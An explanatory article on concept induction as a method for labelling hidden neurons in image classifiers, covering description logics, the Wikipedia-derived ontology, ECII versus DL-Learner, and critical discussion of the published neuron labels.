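# Concept induction: using ontologies and symbolic reasoning to label what hidden neurons detect

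## Neurons, ontologies and the concept induction problem

Concept induction is a method from symbolic artificial intelligence, which works with explicit statements and logical rules. Given two sets of examples and a formal description of their domain, it searches for a logical description that fits the examples in one set and none in the other. A group around Pascal Hitzler, a computer scientist at Kansas State University, has used it since 2017 to explain artificial neural networks and since 2023 to label individual units inside them.

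### Hidden neurons and their activations

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last gives one score per category ("kitchen", "street"). The neurons in between are the hidden neurons. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, run each small filter over the whole image to produce a grid of numbers called a channel. Each channel is treated as one neuron, and its values are averaged to give a single activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns a network's input into one number, which is all that concept induction requires.

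Training sets the network's weights by comparing its final scores with the right answers and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a process repeated many thousands of times. The right answers apply only to the last layer, so no step of training attaches a meaning to a hidden neuron. Reading the weights does not help much either, because the information is spread across a great many connections, as Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*. Some hidden neurons do respond to things people have words for, but someone has to find out which neuron matches which concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), for example, identifies units in a scene classifier that match a range of object concepts.

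### Ontologies, class expressions and entailment

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary for a domain, together with statements in that vocabulary that a program can reason over. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) uses a small one about music. It has two classes, Artist and Label (a record label), and two relations, influence and signedTo. Some of its statements are general: no artist is a label, and whatever an artist signs to must be a label. Others concern individuals: Fugazi is an artist, and Fugazi signed to Dischord Records. Logicians call the general statements the TBox and the statements about individuals the ABox. Some authors use "ontology" for the TBox alone, but Hitzler's group uses it for both together and often calls the combination background knowledge.

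Such statements are written in a description logic. Description logics are formal languages that give up some of the expressive power of ordinary predicate logic so that automated reasoning is usually guaranteed to finish. They underlie OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium made a standard in 2004. Description logics let users build new descriptions, called class expressions, from the classes and relations already in the vocabulary.

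| Notation | Read as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C ⊓ D | C and D | Artist ⊓ Parent: artists who are parents |
| C ⊔ D | C or D | Artist ⊔ Label: anything that is an artist or a label |
| ¬C | not C | ¬Artist: anything that is not an artist |
| ∃r.C | has some r that is a C | ∃signedTo.Label: anything with a signing to some label |
| ∀r.C | has only r's that are C | ∀signedTo.Label: anything that signed to labels only, or to nothing |

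An ontology entails a statement if that statement is true in every situation where all of the ontology's own statements are true. The music ontology would entail that Dischord Records is a label even if nobody had entered that fact, because Fugazi signed to Dischord Records and only a label can be signed to. Programs called reasoners draw such conclusions automatically.

If an ontology lists two sons for a man and no other children, it does not entail that he has only sons, since he may have a daughter whom nobody entered. This "open world" reading makes descriptions with "only" hard to learn, as Lehmann and Hitzler (2009) observed in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, the paper that the neuron studies cite for concept induction. Lehmann and Hitzler gave their software an approximate reasoner that uses a form of closed-world reasoning, in which a fact missing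 from the record counts as false.

### The problem, stated formally

A concept induction problem has three inputs: a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples, and an ontology K in which every example occurs as an individual. The task is to find a class expression E such that

- K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and
- K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N,

where ⊨ stands for "entails" and ⊭ for "does not entail". The two conditions are not mirror images. For a positive example, K must contain enough to prove that E holds. For a negative example it is enough that no such proof exists; K does not have to show that E is false. Where several expressions qualify, Lehmann and Hitzler prefer the shortest, on the principle of Occam's razor.

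In an invented example, six photographs go through a network, and one hidden neuron responds strongly to three of them. People have tagged the objects in each photograph.

| Image | Activation | Set | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street 1 | 9.1 | P | road, car, building |
| Street 2 | 8.4 | P | road, car, tree |
| Street 3 | 8.8 | P | road, truck, building |
| Street 4 | 0.6 | N | road, tree, bench |
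| Kitchen 1 | 0.0 | N | sink, stove, window |
| Kitchen 2 | 0.3 | N | sink, table, window |

The ontology records the tags through a relation called "contains". For example, Street 3 contains an individual truck3, which belongs to the class Truck. In the ontology's short class hierarchy, cars and trucks are vehicles, and vehicles, roads, buildings, benches and kitchen fittings are artefacts.

"Contains a road" holds of all three positives but also of Street 4, a negative, so it classifies five of the six images correctly. An expression's coverage is the share of all images, positive and negative, that it classifies correctly, here 0.83. "Contains a car" excludes every negative but misses Street 3, where the vehicle is a truck, so it also scores 0.83. One step up the hierarchy is "contains a vehicle", or ∃contains.Vehicle. No picture is tagged "vehicle", but Street 3 contains truck3, truck3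 is a truck, and every truck is a vehicle, so K entails that Street 3 contains a vehicle. K entails the same for Streets 1 and 2 because they contain cars, and every car is a vehicle. It does not entail this for any of the three negatives, so coverage is 1. One step further up, "contains an artefact" holds of all six pictures, and coverage drops to 0.5.

The short answer depends on the hierarchy. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies the method to sound recordings with a flat ontology, which has tags but no hierarchy above them. With a flat ontology, the learner in the street case could still reach "contains a car or a truck", which also scores 1, but it could not reach "vehicle". The longer label would fail on a photograph of a bus.

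"Contains a road and contains a vehicle" is also an exact solution, and it ranks below "contains a vehicle" only because it is longer. All the vehicles in these pictures happen to be on roads, so the examples cannot show whether the neuron would respond to a car in a showroom. Even an induced label that fits perfectly depends on the examples as much as on the neuron.

### Why approximate solutions are the norm

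Real data rarely allow a perfect fit. If the person tagging Street 3 had overlooked the truck, "contains a vehicle" would fall to 0.83. The expression "contains a car or a building" would still fit exactly, but it would be a worse account of the neuron than the approximate one. If Street 3 had been tagged with road, tree and bench, the same as Street 4, no class expression built from this vocabulary could separate the two pictures. The neuron may also respond to something that has no tag, such as a texture. For that reason, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) used measurements of texture, edges and brightness in place of object names.

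Most learners therefore maximise a score that reaches 1 when both formal conditions hold (Zhang, Röder and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*). The score a useful answer needs depends on the task. Lehmann and Hitzler set their program to predict which chemical compounds cause cancer, and it did best when allowed to misclassify up to 30 percent of its training examples. It then classified 67.7 percent of held-out compounds correctly, more than the rival systems in their comparison. Labels for neurons fit their examples much more closely but are still approximate. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) lists 32 labels with coverage between 0.892 and 0.998.

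### From ontology engineering to hidden neurons

Lehmann and Hitzler wrote their paper, published online in 2009 and in print in 2010, for people who build ontologies, without neural networks in mind. Many knowledge bases held large amounts of data about individuals but hardly any general definitions, because writing definitions by hand takes a lot of work. A program that could propose definitions from examples would save some of that effort. One of their test problems was to recover the definition of an uncle from family records. A correct answer is a male who has a sibling with children, or whose spouse has a sibling with children. They adapted their search technique from inductive logic programming, an older line of research on learning logical rules from examples, and released the software as DL-Learner.

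Sarker and colleagues presented the first attempt to apply concept induction to neural networks at a London workshop in July 2017. They used three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three of indoor warehouses as negative examples, all from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have marked the objects. For background knowledge they chose SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, which arranges about 25,000 common terms in a hierarchy. They linked each photograph to its objects through a single "contains" relation, as in the street example.

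DL-Learner returned ten solutions. Some repeated the tags, such as that the image contains a window, a road or a building. Others replaced Road with more general classes from the hierarchy, Roadway and Transitway, which appear nowhere in the annotations. Two were negative, one for no floor and one for no ceiling, and these hold only if an object missing from the tags is assumed to be missing from the picture. With three photographs on each side, the examples give no reason to choose windows over roads.

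Four further experiments, with somewhat larger sets, showed that the method depends on its inputs. To distinguish market scenes from warehouses and workrooms, DL-Learner proposed "contains a sentient agent", which in practice meant a person. One warehouse photograph also shows a man driving a forklift, but the annotators had not tagged him, so the expression counted as correct. In another run, "contains no furniture" failed to separate warehouses from workrooms because SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture. For mountain scenes, DL-Learner proposed "contains a body of water", which was true of all four photographs in the set but does not define a mountain.

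The experiment also involved no neural network. Sarker and colleagues treated the scene labels that came with the dataset as if a trained classifier had produced them. They explained the difference between groups of photographs, and the study is best read as a demonstration that the method can be run. Its target was input-output behaviour, that is, why a classifier puts a picture in one category and not another. Work on hidden neurons was already being planned. Hitzler (2017), in *Explaining Trained Networks Through Semantic Web Background Knowledge*, a talk at IBM that August, proposed finding groups of hidden neurons that often fire together and using DL-Learner to work out what each group detects.

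That took several years, partly because concept induction was slow. Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, reported that one DL-Learner run on this kind of problem could easily take more than two hours, and the work required thousands of runs. They built a faster, approximate system called ECII.

In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied ECII to hidden neurons, analysing single neurons rather than groups. They used a real network trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, and sorted photographs into positive and negative examples according to one neuron's activation. Their background knowledge was a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. The early results were imprecise. For neuron 5, they reduced the 50 best expressions to 15 keywords, including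 table, floor, window, ceiling, chair and lamp, which together describe almost any furnished room.

A second 2023 paper, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues), kept only the top-ranked expression for each neuron. Neuron 1 was labelled "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. The 2017 explanations added information about known categories such as "outdoor warehouse", whereas a hidden neuron has no prior name to compare with its label. The label's vocabulary comes entirely from the object tags and the ontology, which never enter the network, so a high coverage shows only that the label fits the photographs used to find it. Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a working hypothesis about what activates the neuron.

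The resulting procedure has four steps. Researchers run a set of images through a trained network and record each hidden neuron's activation. For a given neuron, they use the images that activate it strongly as positive examples and those that barely activate it as negative examples. Concept induction then searches the ontology's vocabulary for the class expression that best separates the two sets, and that expression becomes the neuron's label. Finally, the researchers gather new images, some showing the labelled concept and some not, and check which activate the neuron.

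## Preparing the inputs: example images and the ontology

The main series of neuron studies uses the network, sorting rule and ontology that Dalal and colleagues chose in 2023, so any weakness in those choices affects much of the later evidence.

### The network and its photographs

ADE20K contains more than 27,000 images of 365 kinds of scene. Dalal and colleagues picked ten kinds with many images. Six are indoor scenes (kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms and conference rooms) and four are outdoor scenes (streets, highways, skyscrapers and building facades). Several of these share objects such as tables and chairs, so detecting a table is not enough to identify the scene. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial on the method by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, reports a split of 5,500 images for training, 687 for monitoring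 the training (the validation set) and 1,370 for testing.

The group fine-tuned six standard convolutional networks, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. ResNet50V2, which is about fifty layers deep, classified 86.46 percent of the validation images correctly. None of the other five passed 54 percent. The related ResNet152V2 got 94.53 percent of its training images right but only 51.04 percent of the validation images. Gaps this wide between similar designs probably reflect the training settings more than the designs. The group did little tuning because it wanted only a reasonably accurate network to examine.

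The chosen network has a dense layer of 64 neurons just before its output. Each of these neurons receives every value from the previous layer and produces one activation per image, so no averaging over a channel is needed. Dalal and colleagues chose this layer because earlier layers tend to respond to lines, textures and colours, while layers near the output tend to respond to things like boxes and roads, which an ontology of objects can name.

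The researchers passed the 1,370 test images through the network and recorded all 64 activations for each. Fourteen neurons output zero for every image. Neurons of this type commonly output zero when their weighted sum is negative, and training can leave some permanently in that state. A neuron that never fires has no strongly activating images, so it cannot be labeled. The published labels cover the other 50 neurons.

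### Sorting images into positives and negatives

For each neuron, the software finds the highest activation among the 1,370 images, M, and applies two cut-offs:

- P contains every image with an activation of at least 0.8 × M.
- N contains every image with an activation of at most 0.2 × M.

For neuron 1, the "cross_walk" neuron, M was 10.90, so its positive examples are the images that activate it at 8.72 or above, and its negative examples are those at 2.18 or below. Images in between are not used. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) call the thresholds a best guess, intended to fill P with images that clearly show what the neuron detects and to limit overlap with N.

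Leaving out images whose activations fall between the cut-offs can hide part of what a neuron detects. Suppose a neuron responds at full strength to cars and at half strength to buses, so the photographs of buses are left out. "Contains a car" may then separate the remaining images perfectly, and the examples would give no evidence that the neuron also responds to buses.

The rule also depends heavily on the single image that sets M. In the invented example below, the highest activation among ten photographs (A to J) is 10.0, which puts the cut-offs at 8.0 and 2.0. Adding one more photograph, K, with an activation of 16.0 moves the cut-offs to 12.8 and 3.2.

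| Images | Activations | Without K | With K |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 16.0 | not in the set | positive |
| A, B, C, D | 10.0, 9.4, 8.8, 8.3 | positive | unused |
| E, F | 7.1, 5.2 | unused | unused |
| G | 3.0 | unused | negative |
| H, I, J | 1.9, 0.8, 0.0 | negative | negative |

The neuron responds to A, B, C and D exactly as before, but they are no longer in P, which has shrunk from four images to one. The search now has only K to describe, so if K happens to show a rocking horse and no negative does, "contains a rocking horse" is a perfect solution. With a cut-off by rank, such as the 50 most activating images, an outlier would not shrink P in this way.

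The published label tables do not give the size of P for each neuron, but it often seems to be small. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, later gave the same kind of example sets to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 instead of the symbolic learner. The object tags of all the positive images fitted into the prompt, but the group had to cut the negative set to one image per scene class.

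Dalal and colleagues describe the 80 and 20 percent thresholds as ad hoc. In an earlier exploratory experiment they had tried four other ways of dividing the images:

- at least 50 percent of the maximum against below 50 percent
- at least 50 percent against exactly zero
- anything above zero against exactly zero
- at least 80 percent against below 80 percent

For each neuron, they took the 50 best expressions as a word list and measured how often matching images activated the neuron. The results differed little for most neurons. For neuron 0, the four figures ranged from 12.78 to 17.28 percent, though for neuron 14 they ranged from 38.70 to 50.48 percent. The group concluded that the choice mattered little and adopted a stricter rule.

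That only weakly supports the final thresholds. The network in this experiment was not fully trained and classified poorly, and the 80/20 pairing was not among the four options. More importantly, the later studies use only the top expression as the label, and that expression can change while the list of 50 stays much the same.

### A class hierarchy from Wikipedia

The vocabulary comes from an ontology that Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues made from English Wikipedia's category system in 2020 and described in *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI*. Each article became an individual, each category a class, and each subcategory a subclass. The article on Albert Einstein, for example, belonged to 148 categories, including "American inventors", which is a subcategory of "Inventors by nationality". The ontology has only two relations, class membership and subclass. Building it from a downloaded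 copy of Wikipedia's database took about an hour.

Wikipedia's editors do not maintain the categories as a strict hierarchy, and the system contains loops. For example, "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India" were each listed as the broader category of the other. If these links are read as logic, the two classes have the same members. Loops also leave a program with no fixed answer when it looks for a class's parent.

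Sarker and colleagues removed the loops with a breadth-first search, which explores a hierarchy one level at a time. The search starts from Wikipedia's top category, "Main topic classifications", and records each level of subcategories in turn. Suppose B is a subcategory of A, E is a subcategory of B, and A is also a subcategory of E. If the search reaches A first, then B, then E, it discards the link from E back to A and keeps the others.

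| | With loops | Without loops | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,901,708 | 1,860,342 | 2.2% |
| Individuals | 6,145,050 | 6,079,748 | 1.1% |
| Subclass statements | 5,962,463 | 3,973,845 | 33% |
| Class membership statements | 57,335,031 | 27,991,282 | 51% |

The paper reports much smaller losses of 0.02 percent of the classes, 0.01 percent of the individuals and 0.5 percent of the membership statements, apparently because it printed fractions as percentages. The lost membership statements matter little here because the neuron studies use only the class hierarchy. But that hierarchy also lost a third of its subclass statements, which link specific classes to broader ones.

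Sarker and colleagues nevertheless concluded that little information had been lost. They compared the parents of 22 class names that also occur in two other ontologies, SUMO and DBpedia, and found that many were similar. "Beer", for example, falls under alcoholic beverages in SUMO, under beverages and food in DBpedia, and under food and drink in the Wikipedia hierarchy. However, 22 names are a small sample from 1.86 million, and some had different meanings in different ontologies. "Sound" is a body of water in SUMO, but its parents in the Wikipedia hierarchy include "Consciousness" and "Mind".

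Many of the links are also not true subclass relations. The parents of "Building" include "Construction" and "Engineering", although a building is not a kind of engineering. "German inventors" falls under "Science and technology in Germany", and Sarker and colleagues acknowledge that this shows how messy Wikipedia's categories are. The categories group articles by topic, so a reasoner that treats them as classes will get from a concrete object to an academic field in one or two steps.

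The same paper compared the new hierarchy with SUMO, which specialists built by hand and which had 4,558 classes in the version used. Sarker and colleagues repeated the five scene comparisons from the 2017 workshop paper, this time using all the available training images and ECII as the learner. For each comparison, they averaged the coverage of all the solutions ECII returned. The last column below adds the coverage of a baseline expression that matches no images, and so classifies every negative correctly and every positive incorrectly.

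| Positives and negatives | Wikipedia | SUMO | Expression true of no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 markets, 59 workrooms and warehouses | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 85 mountains, 96 markets and workrooms | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3 outdoor warehouses, 52 indoor warehouses | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 55 warehouses, 4 workrooms | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 4 workrooms, 55 warehouses | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Wikipedia matched or beat SUMO in every comparison. But in the two comparisons with only three or four positives, neither ontology did better on average than an expression that describes nothing. Wikipedia had a meaningful advantage only for the mountains and the 55 warehouses. Even there, the scores are averages over long lists of solutions (268 for the warehouses with Wikipedia, 84 with SUMO), whereas a neuron's label is only the first item on its list, so the experiment does not establish which ontology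 gives the better label.

### From object tags to class names

The objects that human annotators marked in each photograph link it to the ontology. For each image, the software makes a small ontology of these objects, and ECII merges it with the Wikipedia hierarchy. The merge uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one word into another. Dalal and colleagues required a distance of zero, so the spelling had to be identical. For example, the tag "door" on one ADE20K image links that image to the class "door".

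Matching by exact spelling is quick and needs no human judgement, but it ignores meaning, as the case of "Sound" shows. It also misses classes whose names differ from the tag by a single letter, such as a plural "s". Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the mappings contain imperfections, and the 2023 paper does not report what share of the tags found a class. Some labels, such as "utensils_canister" and "tanklid", are unlikely names for Wikipedia categories and may be tags that never connected to the hierarchy.

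ADE20K's annotators outlined every object pixel by pixel, but the neuron studies keep only the list of objects present in each image. A car that fills the picture and a distant car produce the same tag. The label "road, car" means that both are somewhere in the image, but the car may not be on the road. A more expressive learner such as DL-Learner could use richer descriptions, but Dalal and colleagues note that it does not scale to an ontology of this size.

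The ontology also leaves out the scene categories, so a kitchen photograph is described only by the objects it contains, such as a sink and a stove. This prevents the network's output categories from being used as labels, but it also means that a neuron that responds to kitchens in general can only be labeled with kitchen objects. For neuron 6, concept induction produced "dishcloth, toaster", while GPT-4, working from object tags for the same neuron, proposed "Kitchen".

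Some of the resulting names are odd, such as "manhole, left_arm", the label for both neurons 27 and 59. ADE20K marks parts of objects as well as whole objects, so the arm most likely belongs to a pedestrian, but the link between the arm and the person is lost. The hierarchy cannot restore it because an arm is a part of a person, not a kind of person.

Other odd names come from synonyms. ADE20K lists many objects under several dictionary terms. A toilet is also a "crapper", a "potty" and a "throne", pipes are also "pipage", and a building is also an "edifice". Synonyms for one tag apply to the same photographs, so they get the same score, and an unusual word can rank above the ordinary one. For neuron 63, "edifice, skyscraper" ranked first and "building, skyscraper" second, both with a coverage of 0.999.

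The choice of synonym matters later, when researchers use the label to search the web for new images. The top label for neuron 62 was "sideboard", but only 21 percent of the images found with that word activated the neuron. The third-ranked label, "buffet", is another name for the same piece of furniture and had the same coverage, yet 84 percent of its images activated the neuron. A web search for "buffet" may well return tables of food, so the two sets of images probably tested different concepts.

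### What the ontology adds to the tags

An ontology should let the learner replace several tags with one broader class, as "vehicle" did in the street example. Sarker and colleagues suggest "Appliance" for a kitchen with a dishwasher, a refrigerator and a microwave. In their tutorial, Dalal and colleagues suggest "motor vehicle" for a neuron that responds to cars, trucks and motorcycles but not bicycles.

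The published labels contain nothing like this. Of the 50 labels, 17 are a single name and 33 join two names with "and". They use 69 different names, and all 69 read as tags or synonyms of tags, naming objects such as "toaster", parts such as "left_foot", and scene features such as "river" and "slope". None is a broader class such as "vehicle", "furniture" or "appliance". The tables do not mark where a name came from, so this count rests on the names themselves, but few are doubtful. "Edifice" sounds general but is a synonym for "building". The second- and third-ranked labels follow the same pattern, with "solid_food" perhaps the closest to a broader class.

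Some labels could have been more general. Neuron 8 is labelled "shower_stall, cistern", neuron 36 "tap, crapper", neuron 56 "flusher, soap_dish" and neuron 57 "shower_stall, screen_door". "Bathroom fixture" would summarise any of these, but no label uses such a class. In a related study with the same ontology, Dalal and colleagues asked for descriptions of what distinguishes one group of photographs from another. They observed that, for photographs of bakeries, ECII named only objects and did not give the broader category.

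The 2017 experiment, by contrast, used DL-Learner and SUMO and did return broader classes such as "Transitway". One likely reason for the difference is the scoring. A broader class covers every image that a narrower one does, and usually others as well, including negatives. When negatives far outnumber positives, a specific tag that appears in almost none of the negatives is hard for a broader class to outscore. The loose upper levels of the Wikipedia hierarchy may add to the problem, since a class such as "Engineering" doesn't help describe a photograph.

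The size of the ontology also matters less than it seems, because a class can describe what the photographs contain only if some object in them falls under it. The hierarchy includes "German Nobel laureates", for example, but no tag in a picture of a kitchen or a highway falls under that class. Dalal and colleagues present the two million classes as a very large pool of possible explanations, but the usable pool consists of the tags in the 1,370 images and the classes above them.

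Researchers could test directly whether the hierarchy affects the labels by running ECII twice on the same positive and negative examples, once with the Wikipedia hierarchy and once with only the list of tags. If the labels for all 50 neurons were the same, the hierarchy would have contributed nothing to them. None of these papers reports such a run, or one with a smaller ontology for labelling neurons. The comparison with SUMO involved scene categories and changed the ontology's size, structure and names all at once.

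Dalal and colleagues compare their labels with CLIP-Dissect's, which come from a flat list of 20,000 common English words, and they credit their better results to richer background knowledge. But CLIP-Dissect also uses a different method, matching words to images with a pretrained neural network, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the vocabulary. Their 2026 article lists the size and specificity of the ontology as a question for future work.

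### The case for an ontology, and the cost of annotation

Many other methods that explain networks through concepts start from a short list of concepts chosen by hand, so researchers can only find what they thought to include. Dalal and colleagues call it an unfounded conjecture that categories people choose in advance would suit a neural network. With concept induction, nobody selects candidate concepts for a particular neuron, which removes one source of confirmation bias.

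People still select the possible labels, but at an earlier stage. ADE20K's annotators decided which objects to mark and what to call them, and a feature they did not mark cannot become a label. Researchers also choose the ontology, the one step that Dalal and colleagues exclude when they describe the method as fully automatable. In their 2023 paper, they say that they based the vocabulary on objects mostly because suitable data were available, and that neurons may instead respond to contrast, colour or the arrangement of lines.

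The argument for using an ontology is stronger in specialised fields. A list of common English words is unlikely to include "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) or "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), and a network that reads chest X-rays may well have neurons for both. Medicine also has carefully maintained hierarchies, in which moving up a level leads to a real category of disease rather than a loosely related topic, so a hierarchy would be most likely to add something to the tags here. Dalal and colleagues propose medical ontologies for such cases, but the 2026 article reports no medical experiment. The specialised terms would still have to come from annotations, because "cardiomegaly" cannot become a label unless someone has marked an X-ray as showing it or something that falls under it.

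Annotation is the most laborious part of the method. The network can train without object tags, so only the images used to find the labels need them, 1,370 in this case. ADE20K already had these tags, but medical images would need specialists to tag them. CLIP-Dissect, by contrast, can work with any set of untagged images. Dalal and colleagues suggest reducing the work with pseudo-labels, which are tags predicted by a model. However, they argue for concept induction partly because it avoids using black-box models to explain a network, and pseudo-labels would introduce one at the first step.

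## How the reasoner searches for a concept

Once the images are sorted and tagged, a program has to find the class expression that separates them. It cannot try every expression, because there are infinitely many ways to combine them with "and" and "or". Concept induction systems differ mainly in which expressions they try and how they check each one.

### Refining candidates step by step

DL-Learner and its main algorithm, CELOE, search from the general to the specific. They start with the most general class, written ⊤, to which everything belongs. A refinement operator produces more specific versions of it, for example by replacing a class with one of its subclasses or by adding a condition. As Sarker and Hitzler describe it, the program scores each new candidate on the examples, keeps the best and refines those. It repeats this until it finds a perfect solution or, failing that, returns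 an approximate one.

In the street example from the first section, the positives were three street photographs with vehicles, and the negatives were a fourth street and two kitchens. Part of a search on these six images might look like this:

| Candidate | Positives matched | Negatives matched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything (⊤) | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| contains an artefact | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| contains a kitchen fitting | 0 | 2 | 0.17 |
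| contains a road | 3 | 1 | 0.83 |
| contains a vehicle | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| contains a car | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |

Making an expression more specific can only remove matches. "Contains a kitchen fitting" matches no positive, so nothing more specific can match one either, and the program can drop that whole branch. "Contains an artefact" scores no better than ⊤, but "contains a vehicle" lies just below it in the hierarchy. The program could miss the answer if it dropped every candidate that brought no immediate gain, so it has to keep some mediocre ones, and the number to test grows quickly.

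### What the repeated checks cost

To score a candidate expression, DL-Learner calls an external reasoner to work out which examples the ontology places under it. For expressive description logics, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology in the worst case, and it is often slow in practice too. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for several reasoners on a chemical compound dataset with 22,372 individuals. On average, Pellet took 10.1 seconds to retrieve the members of a class expression, and HermiT took 49.5 seconds. At Pellet's speed, testing 1,000 candidates would take almost three hours.

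That fits with the DL-Learner runs of over two hours that Sarker and Hitzler reported for the 2017 photograph problems, although their own timed comparison stopped DL-Learner after 75 minutes at most. Even a small neuron study would be slow at that rate. In their first 2023 paper, Dalal and colleagues analysed 29 neurons under three sorting rules, which took 87 runs. At two hours each, those runs would have taken more than a week.

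Sarker and Hitzler saw that much of this work was unnecessary. The ontology stays the same from run to run, and only the examples change. The examples are also simple, because each image links directly to its objects and the objects have no further links. For labelling, a short answer found quickly is more useful than a guarantee that no better answer exists.

### ECII: one call to the reasoner

Their system, ECII (pronounced "easy"), calls the reasoner only once per run and does the rest with set operations. It has three steps.

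1. **Add complex classes.** ECII builds a finite set of expressions from the ontology's classes using "and" and "has some", and gives each a name, so that it can treat them like ordinary classes. By default, an expression may contain up to three uses of each. Leaving out "or" and "not" keeps these expressions within a simple description logic that allows fast reasoning.
2. **List all memberships.** The reasoner works out which individuals belong to which named classes, including the new ones. In the street example, the list for Vehicle would contain the two cars and the truck.
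3. **Assemble and score candidates.** ECII combines the lists by intersection, union and subtraction. It can score a candidate by counting, without another call to the reasoner.

The solutions have a fixed form:

A ⊓ ∃R₁.C₁ ⊓ … ⊓ ∃Rₗ.Cₗ

Here A is a named class, each R is a relation, and each C is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative has the form B ⊓ ¬(D₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Dₖ), meaning a B that is none of the Ds. With "contains" as the only relation, one possible solution is "contains a vehicle that is not a truck, or contains a bench". Sarker and Hitzler chose this form because they expected people to find it easy to read.

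ECII assembles the solutions in three rounds. It first builds alternatives from at most three classes each and keeps the 50 best. It then joins up to three of these with "or", which gives 20,875 possible combinations, and again keeps the 50 best. Finally, it builds complete solutions and scores them on the examples:

accuracy(S) = (|P ∩ ↓S| + |N \ ↓S|) / |P ∪ N|

where ↓S is the set of examples that satisfy S according to ECII's lists. If two candidates tie, the shorter one ranks higher.

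The first two rounds score a class by counting correctly classified objects rather than images. The six photographs in the street example contain 18 objects, nine in the positives and nine in the negatives. "Vehicle" classifies 12 of them correctly, namely the three vehicles in the positives and all nine objects in the negatives. "Road, vehicle or building" classifies 16 correctly, so it ranks higher. But it also matches the fourth street, so it classifies only five of the six images correctly, while "vehicle" classifies all six correctly. If "vehicle" is still among the 50 candidates kept, the last round corrects the order by counting images. With hundreds of object types, ECII could discard a good label before it counts images.

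Another default setting could affect the labels even more. Before it starts, ECII deletes every class that occurs in both the positive and the negative examples. In the street example, it deletes "road" because of one negative photograph. With hundreds of negatives, it would delete almost every common object and broad class, which would help explain why the published neuron labels contain no broad classes. However, the first 2023 study probably kept these common classes. Its results for neuron 5 included "floor" and "window", which must also have occurred in many of the negative images.

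The first step cannot have run in full on the Wikipedia hierarchy either. Its 1.86 million classes form about 1.7 trillion pairs, before counting longer expressions. The neuron studies must have restricted this step, most likely to classes that match objects in the photographs.

One two-part label for neuron 5 was ∃imageContains.(WN_Flooring ⊓ Window). In description logic, this means that the image contains a single object that is both flooring and a window. Dalal and colleagues read such labels as two separate things in one picture, which would be written ∃imageContains.WN_Flooring ⊓ ∃imageContains.Window. ECII seems to have scored them in this looser way too. Under the strict reading, most such pairs would match no image and so tie with each other, but in the ranked list for neuron 5 they are scattered among the single classes.

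### ECII compared with DL-Learner

Sarker and Hitzler tested both systems on nine sets of problems. Five were standard tests from the earlier DL-Learner work, such as defining "uncle" from family records (Forte) and recognising a pair or a straight in poker. The other four used ADE20K photographs linked to the SUMO ontology. An axiom is a single statement in the ontology. A full reasoner checked the accuracies wherever it could. The ECII figures are for its default settings.

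| Problem set | Axioms | DL-Learner, seconds | ECII, seconds | DL-Learner, accuracy | ECII, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinyang (family relations) | 157 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
| Trains | 273 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forte (uncle) | 341 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| Poker | 1,368 | 0.066 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Moral Reasoner | 4,666 | 0.1 | 5.47 | 1.000 | 0.785 |
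| ADE20K I | 4,714 | 577.3 | 1.966 | 0.926 | 0.416 |
| ADE20K II | 7,300 | 983.4 | 20.8 | 1.000 | 0.673 |
| ADE20K III | 12,193 | 4,500 (limit) | 51 | 0.375 | 0.937 |
| ADE20K IV | 47,468 | 4,500 (limit) | 116 | 0.375 | not checked |

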